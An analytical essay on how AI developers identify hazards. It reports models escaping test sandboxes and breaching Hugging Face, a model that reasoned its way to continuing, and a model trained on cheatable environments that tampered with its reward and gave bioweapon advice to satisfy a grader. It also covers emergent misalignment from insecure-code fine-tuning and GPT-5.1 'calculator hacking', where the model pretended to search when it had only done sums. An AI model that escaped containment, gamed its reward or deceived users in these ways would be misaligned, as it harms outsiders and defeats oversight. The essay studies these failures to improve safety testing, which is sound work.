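OpenAI had good monitoring tools but hadn't turned them on for these tests. It had focused on internal use of its models and its main training runs, which it considered the highest-risk workloads. It later calculated that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

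Anthropic had a similar gap. The closest of its eight sabotage pathways is a model escaping and operating independently, but these models were still doing their assigned exercise, on the wrong targets. Anthropic acknowledged that a test range with only fictional scenarios can look low-risk and that it needs to change how it models such threats. It had begun a company-wide security drive in April, but Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that this work overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties.

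It's harder to say whether the models' behaviour was a surprise. In September, Anthropic attributed the incidents to recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model reads the evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and concluded that they weren't a new kind of misalignment. It had seen milder forms of both problems before. For example, one model had reasoned its way into price-fixing in a business simulation, and another had searched for users' credentials. But Anthropic's pre-release audits hadn't shown that the problem was this severe. It had never tested models on a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the systems were real and had no solution within the permitted area.

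Exercises without a known solution were a big part of OpenAI's incident too. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test. Those tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed in their messages.

A HAZOP of the test environment might have caught this. If the intention is "the model solves the task inside a sealed environment", applying the guide word "no" gives "no solution" and "no seal". An analyst would then have to consider both at once, with the usual safeguards off and nobody watching. People missed this sort of combination before Deepwater Horizon. This is easy to say in hindsight, but a test environment does have the definite purpose that HAZOP needs.

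Anthropic took a while after the incidents to work out what the hazard was. In July it described them as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, largely because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. By September it thought the models' reasoning was biased, and regretted having relied on their own account of their beliefs. A developer that accepted the first explanation would have fixed the internet connection but not the models' behaviour.

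Both companies changed their practices within weeks. By the end of August, Anthropic was asking testing partners to verify that the sandbox is sealed, confirm that each task has a solution, and tell the model what it may and may not attack. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and required monitoring for all training and evaluations in which its more capable models use tools.

The documents changed more slowly. OpenAI was already rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August, but its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* reported on 28 September that the company was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices.

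OpenAI again stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because a research model had used a configuration error to get limited internet access, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). This time, OpenAI's monitors caught the access. In November, California sued OpenAI over what the state counts as at least 80 escapes from testing environments.

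### Manipulation: one company drops it, another adds it

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cyberattack, CBRN and model autonomy. In August 2024, OpenAI rated GPT-4o borderline medium risk for persuasion and low risk for the other three. OpenAI's policy at the time was not to release any model it rated above medium, as Fortune (2025) noted, so it might have had to withhold a more persuasive model.

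*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) had already warned of automated, personally targeted propaganda.

OpenAI dropped the persuasion category in April 2025, saying that persuasion risks don't fit its criteria and that many of them need society-wide solutions. It said it would rely on its ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and on investigating misuse after release.

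OpenAI didn't say which of its five criteria persuasion fails, but persuasion may meet three of them. It is presumably measurable, because OpenAI had been measuring it, partly by comparing its models' arguments with people's arguments on a Reddit forum. Very cheap mass persuasion could also count as new, because OpenAI compares a harm with what people could do using the tools of 2021 and treats a large fall in cost as a difference. And it's easy to describe a plausible route to harm.

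The remaining criteria are severity and the requirement that the harm be either immediate or impossible to remedy. A manipulated election may not kill anyone, and its damage may spread over years, but it is hard to undo.

On 22 September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold to its frontier safety framework for models that could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, resulting in severe harm. It said the addition put its own research on manipulation into practice.

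No great manipulation disaster happened between April and September, and both companies could read the same research, so their disagreement was about screening.

OpenAI has a decent argument, because an influence campaign depends on fake accounts, distribution and a receptive audience, and a pre-release test of the model shows none of these. But OpenAI can't monitor models that people run on their own computers, and it released two such models in August 2025.

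European rules then led OpenAI to restore the category, at least formally. Its Frontier Governance Framework, published 13 months after it dropped persuasion, lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks. But OpenAI estimates probability and severity only for the other three. Those also have three capability tiers each, while manipulation has none. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" because it considers this such a young area of systemic risk, although it was already tracking the hazard in 2023.

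Google's and OpenAI's decisions therefore differ less in which risks the companies now list than in what happens once a risk is listed. A reader who checked only whether each company mentions manipulation would now conclude that they agree.

### Emergent misalignment

The hazard in the last case is the only one that seems to have been new to everyone. Betley, Tan and colleagues reported it in February 2025 in *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws. The user hadn't asked for the flaws, and the answers didn't mention them.

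As expected, the model learned to write insecure code. It also began to give alarming answers to questions unrelated to code. For example, it wrote that AI should enslave humans and gave dangerous suggestions to a bored user. On eight questions the researchers selected, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, while the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers.

The wider change in behaviour depended on the apparent purpose of the code. When the users in the training examples asked for flawed code for a security class, the model learned to write it without the wider change. The model that did change still refused many harmful requests that a jailbroken model would accept, so it had not simply lost its safeguards.

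Betley and colleagues found this by accident while studying whether models can describe habits they learned in training. One of their test models wrote insecure code, and its answers about itself were strange enough that they started asking it about other things.

Before publishing, they gave other safety researchers a list of possible experimental results, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers found the real results highly surprising. This is better evidence than most claims of surprise, because people tend to call a result obvious once they know it's true. But the survey measured reactions to results someone else had written down. To identify the hazard, the researchers would have had to think of it themselves, and presumably even fewer could have done that.

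A partial precedent came in 2023, when Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed that further training can weaken a model's safeguards even when the training data are harmless. Their paper would have given a developer a reason to check whether its fine-tuned models still refused harmful requests, but not to question a coding model about humanity.

None of the frameworks of the time named this hazard, although broad categories such as loss of control would cover some of its worst consequences. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, a fine-tuned version of a model below the "High" capability threshold ordinarily needs no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe that its capabilities have increased significantly. This rule would ordinarily exempt a model like the one Betley and colleagues had described in a paper published seven weeks earlier, which fine-tuning had made much worse behaved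 but no more capable.

Researchers addressed this hazard faster than the framework did. By June 2025, OpenAI had published a study that traced the effect to patterns inside the model and showed that a little more training on good answers largely reversed it.

By 2026 Anthropic faced a closely related problem in practice. Its researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments in which it could cheat. In simulations, that model then broke out of its sandbox, tampered with its own reward and gave advice on making bioweapons to satisfy a grader. Anthropic had already frozen changes to its training environments for about a month that April and had flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems such as cheating and broken tasks. It never found a single root cause for the break-ins during security tests (the second case), but it suspects that the environment flaws it failed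 to remove (the fourth case) contributed to them.

### How the cases sort

Only emergent misalignment fits Aven's first kind of surprise, an event unknown to everyone. The break-ins combine the other two kinds. Some people at OpenAI had seen the warning signs, but the people running the response hadn't understood them, as with John's poison. OpenAI had also judged other workloads riskier, which is closer to Fukushima. The GPT-4o update is also mostly like Fukushima, because OpenAI knew about sycophancy but underrated it. Manipulation is so far a disagreement about screening rather than a surprise, and either company could turn out to be right.

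Three of these four hazards were in print before they caused trouble, but we can't infer that the same share holds for hazards in general. The cases were chosen because they were prominent and well documented, and a different four could give a different split. A worse problem is that the sample can't include hazards nobody has noticed, so it would look the same whether there were none or fifty.

The cases can still disprove a few general claims. A developer can describe a hazard in print and still not test for it, as OpenAI did with emotional reliance in its own system card. The break-ins showed that a developer can also have a category in its framework without having thought of the relevant scenario. And researchers found at least one important hazard through luck and curiosity, while studying something else.

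| | Flattery and emotional reliance | Break-ins during security tests | Manipulation | Emergent misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First described** | Sycophancy by 2022; reliance on GPT-4o in August 2024 | Escape: decades ago; a small real case in September 2024 | By 2018 | February 2025 |
| **Tracked by a framework?** | Not by OpenAI | Partly: escape, but not harm to outsiders from testing | By OpenAI until April 2025; by Google DeepMind from September 2025 | Not by name |
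| **What brought it to notice** | Users' complaints | OpenAI: a security alert, after the victim's announcement. Anthropic: OpenAI's disclosure | Already well known | An accident during other research |
| **Time to change** | 3 days to begin withdrawing the update; 6 months to add reliance tests | 70 days from first sign to OpenAI's disclosure; new controls within about 6 weeks | 13 months until OpenAI listed it again, without capability tiers | About 4 months to OpenAI's study |
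| **Kind of surprise** | Known but underrated | Known to some staff, and underrated | None so far | Unknown to everyone |

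## Whether any procedure can find hazards no one has named

Researchers found emergent misalignment by accident, which leaves open whether a deliberate search could have found it. A sceptic would say no, because people need a way to recognise what they are searching for, and they base that on what they already know. An AI judge that scores for deception and sycophancy finds new examples of them, and an engineer who combines the word "no" with "payment" finds a missing payment. Such searches would miss a truly new kind of hazard. Meno raises the same puzzle in one of Plato's dialogues when he asks Socrates how he can look for something without knowing what it is.

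The published record gives some support to doubts that any procedure can find hazards no one has named. For example, Anthropic searched its usage data for "unknown unknowns" and reported no new kinds of harm.

The usual reply is that people can recognise a harm without knowing its cause. Ships' doctors could see that sailors were dying of scurvy centuries before anyone knew vitamin C existed. Similarly, a tester who sees an AI agent empty a bank account can recognise the harm without having a name for what went wrong inside the agent. Deaths, lost money and systems that ignore commands are fairly easy to recognise, so a developer can look for these outcomes and work out the causes afterwards.

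OpenAI has an example of such a procedure working, at least in hindsight. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations without identifying details, cut them off after a user's message and had a different model write the next reply. An automated audit then looked for misbehaviour that didn't fit any known category. GPT-5.1 had a habit, which OpenAI calls calculator hacking, of using its web browser to do sums while behaving as if it had searched for something. OpenAI ran the audit on GPT-5.1 only after release, but concluded that the audit would have caught the habit beforehand.

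Calculator hacking is a way of deceiving users, but almost anything looks like a variant of a known harm if the categories are broad enough. The narrower description is useful because a developer can write a test for calculator hacking but not for deception in general.

The reply has limits, because a tester can only recognise a harm that happens during the test, and some harms appear months after release or only when millions of people use a model. Others are hard to trace to AI at all, like the credit model that penalises certain postcodes. People also have to agree that something is a harm. If some AI systems turned out to be capable of suffering, a tester who had never considered this could read thousands of transcripts and see nothing wrong. So the sceptic is right about harms that nobody would recognise, but a good search can find new ways of causing harms that people already know about.

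### Estimating what a search has missed

The results of a search give some indication of how much it missed, but not of what it missed. If a naturalist keeps catching the same few species, there are probably few left to find, but if many species have turned up only once, there are probably others that haven't turned up yet.

The statistician I. J. Good published a formula for this in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing. Suppose testers report n findings, and f₁ is the number of kinds they have seen exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate is:

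chance that the next finding is of a new kind ≈ f₁ / n

Anne Chao's formula estimates how many kinds exist in total. If the testers have seen S kinds so far, and f₂ of them exactly twice, then:

total number of kinds ≥ S + f₁² / (2f₂)

Suppose a red team reports 200 findings of 60 kinds, of which 24 appeared once and 12 twice. The chance that the next finding is of a new kind is about 24/200, or 12%. Chao's formula gives at least 60 + 24²/(2 × 12) = 84 kinds in total, so the team has missed at least 24.

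Chao's figure is a minimum because the testers' results could reflect either a few uncommon unseen kinds or many very rare ones. The 12% could come from 24 kinds that each have a 0.5% chance of being the next finding, or from 240 kinds with a 0.05% chance each.

With 200 findings, even the 12% is quite uncertain. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which uses the same estimation method, gives a formula for its maximum error. At 95% confidence, the error could be as large as 36 percentage points for 200 findings, so the true chance could be as high as 48%. For 10,000 findings, the error would be at most about 5 points.

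*An Upper Bound on the Probability* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) recommends the Good–Turing estimate to software companies deciding whether to release a product. It calls the estimate an upper bound because the estimate slightly overstates the risk on average. In a simulation of a program with 20 equally common bugs, 25 reports gave an average estimate of 29.3%, compared with a true chance of 27.7% of meeting an unseen bug. But the estimate was too low in 47% of the simulated samples, so a company that used it once would have had a nearly even chance of underestimating the risk.

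Developers also tend to check their results as they go. If they stop testing as soon as the estimated chance of a new kind of failure looks low enough, they will often stop when the estimate happens to be too low. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, worked out an upper limit on this chance that remains valid whenever the developer stops. They tried it on about 5,000 real sessions with AI coding agents, in which they had found 538 kinds of failure. At the start, a session had roughly a 15% chance of containing a new kind of failure. The method needed about 3,000 sessions on average to certify that this chance had fallen below 10%.

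That is a lot of testing for a modest assurance, especially as most of these failures were presumably ordinary coding mistakes. Li and colleagues also have to assume that someone can tell whether a session contains a failure and whether it is new. The sceptic doubts that assumption, and their statistics don't resolve the sceptic's doubt.

### Where the estimates break down

The Good–Turing formula assumes that each finding is an independent random draw, but red-teamers' findings aren't. If one tester discovers a trick and colleagues send in 100 variations of it, the estimate falls from 24/200 (12%) to 24/300 (8%), although nobody has looked anywhere new. If the company instead tells testers not to report duplicates, every kind appears exactly once and the estimate is 100%.

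These formulas can still work when the draws aren't independent. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied them to fuzzing, in which a program runs software on many generated inputs to find bugs. The fuzzer's draws weren't independent because it chose new inputs based partly on the results of earlier ones. The estimates still became more accurate with more testing, over a total of about eight months of fuzzing on six programs. But a fuzzer can run an enormous number of tests, while a red team may produce only a few hundred findings.

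The estimate also depends on how the analyst sorts the findings into kinds. If the analyst merges the 60 kinds into ten broad ones, each may have appeared more than once, and the estimated chance of finding a new kind would then be zero.

Another problem is that hazards change when the model changes. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas describe bugs that users can't reach because an earlier bug stops the program first. Similarly, if a model can't finish a long task, testers can't see any harm it would do by finishing, but its successor may finish. Li and colleagues can correct for differences between the tested tasks and real use, but only if the developer knows what those differences are.

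The most serious limitation is that the formulas measure how often hazards occur but not how severe they are. The red team's 24 missing kinds could all be trivial, or one could be catastrophic. A hazard that occurs in one conversation in 100 million would almost certainly not appear in testing, however severe it was.

*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) offers a version that weights the probability of each under-tested situation by its consequences. This could help when a developer can list the situations in advance, as with a machine with a limited number of operating conditions, but nobody can assign a weight to a hazard that nobody has described. Li and colleagues acknowledge that no amount of sampling can put an upper limit on the expected harm if an event too rare to detect could do unlimited damage.

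### Comparing two teams' lists

Safety engineers have a related method that works on hazards that people think of, as well as on test results. It comes from biology. According to *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, Petersen devised it in 1896 to estimate the number of fish migrating into a Danish fjord. Biologists catch some animals, mark and release them, then see how many of the next catch have marks. For hazards, two teams make separate lists:

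estimated total = (hazards on list 1 × hazards on list 2) / hazards on both lists

Caseley, Guerra and Froome (2006), in *Measuring Hazard Identification*, had an unusually good opportunity to try this. Two contractors were competing to supply the same equipment to the UK Ministry of Defence, and each had to keep its own hazard log. Independent safety auditors matched the entries:

| | Halfway through | At the end |
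|---|---|---|
| Contractor 1's hazards | 45 | 40 |
| Contractor 2's hazards | 33 | 41 |
| On both lists | 22 | 35 |
| Found by at least one contractor | 56 | 46 |
| Estimated total | 67.5 | 46.9 |

By the end, each contractor had apparently found 85% to 87.5% of the hazards, but one had missed excessive vibration and the other had missed poor ventilation, both ordinary hazards.

These percentages are much higher than the 55% of contributing factors that Suokas and Pyy estimated from accident records. Comparing the lists probably overstates the share of hazards the contractors found. Both used HAZOP, checklists and experience from similar projects, so they could easily have missed the same hazards. Both were also likely to find the obvious hazards, which increases the overlap between their lists and makes the estimated total too low.

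Software researchers confirmed this problem using documents with defects they had planted. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) found that the formulas generally underestimated the number of defects, and that none was accurate enough to recommend with fewer than four inspectors. A formula that allows some defects to be harder to find than others gave the best results. *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* (Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam) also found underestimation, and proposed correcting for it with data from past inspections. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues) concluded that the field still needed experience of using the method in practice.

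The method fails badly if the teams have read the same documents. The EU Code and the framework from Shanghai emphasise roughly the same four risks, so the formula would give an estimate of only four in total.

Used carefully, though, the method could help check a claim like Anthropic's that its "threat modeling is sufficient". Anthropic could ask a second team, ideally from outside, to list sabotage pathways without seeing the existing eight. If the second team listed ten pathways and eight matched Anthropic's, that would suggest Anthropic's search had about an 80% chance of finding any given pathway. If the chance that an important pathway was missing had been 50% beforehand, finding none in a search with that success rate would lower it to about 17%. This would be optimistic, for the same reasons as the contractors' percentages, but Anthropic has not published any figure. The two extra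 pathways would probably be more useful than the percentage.

### When testers see nothing

Even when a search finds no examples of a behaviour, statisticians can estimate an upper limit on its rate. If the behaviour has probability p in each trial, the chance of never seeing it in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Statisticians therefore use a "rule of three" and say with 95% confidence that a behaviour not seen in n trials has a rate below about 3/n. For example, if a behaviour appears in none of the 2,300 sessions in Anthropic's automated audit, its rate in such sessions is probably below 1 in 770.

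The rule of three assumes that the auditor would have noticed the behaviour, which is a bigger assumption for an unnamed hazard. Williams and colleagues allowed for missed behaviours when they predicted that no new type of misalignment would occur in more than about 0.003% of GPT-5.4's ChatGPT replies. They then audited about 700,000 samples of real traffic from after the release. Their limit was about seven times higher than the rule of three would have given, because they assumed that the audit would only be certain to notice a behaviour that occurred at least ten times, and because they allowed for up to ten new types.

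The audit found no new types. That result seems to be the closest any developer has come to publishing a limit on what it might have missed. No developer appears to have published a Good–Turing or Chao estimate for its own red-teaming.

OpenAI's limit still allows a lot of misbehaviour. If 800 million people each received one reply a week, a behaviour just below the limit could occur about 23,000 times a week. The samples also excluded business customers, conversations with attached files, and OpenAI's coding agent, so they provide little evidence about agents with access to a company's systems. The assumption about noticing ten cases is also largely untested, since the main evidence for it is calculator hacking, which was fairly common.

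A test can also come out clean because it differs from real use. OpenAI's simulation predicted that calculator hacking would appear in 1.7 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies. The actual rate was 35.2 per 100,000, about 21 times the prediction, apparently because the simulated environment didn't match the real one closely enough.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to get more information out of tests in which nothing goes wrong. A model may refuse a dangerous request 999 times and comply once. Someone who asks only once will probably see a refusal, but the small chance of compliance matters when people make millions of requests. The researchers, mostly at Anthropic, used the following method:

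1. Choose a behaviour, such as giving instructions for making a dangerous chemical, and collect between 100 and 1,000 requests that might produce it.
2. Estimate the probability that each request produces the behaviour, either by asking many times or from the probabilities the model assigns to its own words.
3. Take the ten highest probabilities and work out how the highest one grows as the number of requests increases. On a suitable scale, the relationship is close to a straight line.
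4. Extend the line to the number of requests expected after release.

Forecasts of the most dangerous request among 90,000, made from 900 requests, were within a factor of ten of the truth in 86% of the misuse tests, and in 72% across all the sample sizes tried. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. This improvement matters because a forecast that is too low gives false reassurance.

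They also predicted how often models answering multiple-choice questions would choose options such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The average error was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. But a model may behave differently when doing a task than when answering questions.

A forecast that is off by a factor of ten can still be good enough for deciding whether a behaviour will happen once a year or every hour. The forecasts are less reliable for real attackers, who change their requests when the first ones fail. Jones and colleagues tested only requests of the same type as those in the original sample.

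The method doesn't find unnamed hazards, because someone has to choose the behaviour in step 1. A developer could choose a very broad behaviour, such as "any reply that a judge considers seriously dangerous". The ten highest probabilities might then come from several unrelated problems, and it's unclear whether they would still follow a predictable line.

### Preparing for hazards that stay unnamed

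Some safeguards work without anyone knowing what will go wrong. For the coding agent that pays a company's bills, a total spending limit of $20,000 a day would reduce the damage from double payments, instructions hidden in an invoice, and causes nobody has thought of. But it would also block the monthly payroll unless the finance manager lifted it on payday. Keeping an agent off the internet or giving it access to fewer files works similarly.

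Campos and colleagues include containment and deployment controls in their framework, but how strong these safeguards must be depends on measured indicators of risk. An unnamed hazard has no indicator, so it can't trigger stronger safeguards. A developer can partly compensate with a safety margin, by applying stronger safeguards before its tests show they are necessary. Engineers similarly build bridges to carry more than the expected load, which also protects against some mistakes they don't know they have made.

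Staged release limits how many people a new hazard can reach. Suppose a model seriously harms one user in 100,000. A release to 10,000 people would have only about a 10% chance of harming anyone, so it would probably reveal nothing. A release to a million would harm about ten people, and a release to 800 million about 8,000. Pausing at a million gives the developer a chance to notice the problem before it harms thousands, if the harm shows up quickly and somebody connects it to the model.

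The total harm also depends on how quickly the developer can detect a problem and reverse the release. Reversal takes preparation, such as keeping the previous model ready to run and being able to cancel an agent's passwords immediately. It isn't always possible, because a developer can't recall an open-weight model from the people who have downloaded it or take back what someone has learned about building a weapon.

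### Longer lists or better safeguards

There is a good case for spending more of the money on general safeguards, which protect against both named and unnamed hazards, including those a company has wrongly screened out. Three of the four hazards in the recent cases had already been described in print, so adding entries to a list might not have prevented much. New entries also become harder to find. If each finding has a 12% chance of revealing a new kind of hazard, a red team needs about eight findings to discover one, and that number rises as the search goes on.

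"General" safeguards work only against some types of harm. Neither a spending limit nor an isolated computer helps a lonely person who has become dependent on a chatbot. Someone has to imagine at least the type of harm to choose a suitable safeguard. Staged release and monitoring are also weak against sabotage that stays hidden until much later.

General safeguards have hazards of their own. The test environments that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models got out of in 2026 were supposed to contain misbehaviour whatever its cause, but each had a way onto the internet. Developers need hazard identification to find weaknesses like these. Once a hazard has been named, a specific fix may also take few resources. Testing for sycophancy, for example, takes far fewer than monitoring every conversation for anything strange.

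Suppose unlisted hazards cause an expected $30 million of harm a year. A longer search finds the hazards responsible for a third of this harm, and specific fixes prevent 90% of that third, or $9 million a year. If only unlisted hazards count, a general safeguard that costs the same as the search and fixes would have to prevent more than 30% of the harm to do better. The safeguard would also reduce harm from listed hazards, so the percentage it needs is somewhat lower.

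Nobody seems to have measured that percentage for AI. OpenAI calculated that its current monitoring would have given early warning of the Hugging Face break-in, but it did so after it knew about the break-in. A fairer test would be to give a team only the information available before a past incident, ask it to design general safeguards, and see whether those safeguards would have limited the damage. Repeating this for a few dozen incidents would give developers a rough idea of how much protection they get against hazards they haven't named.
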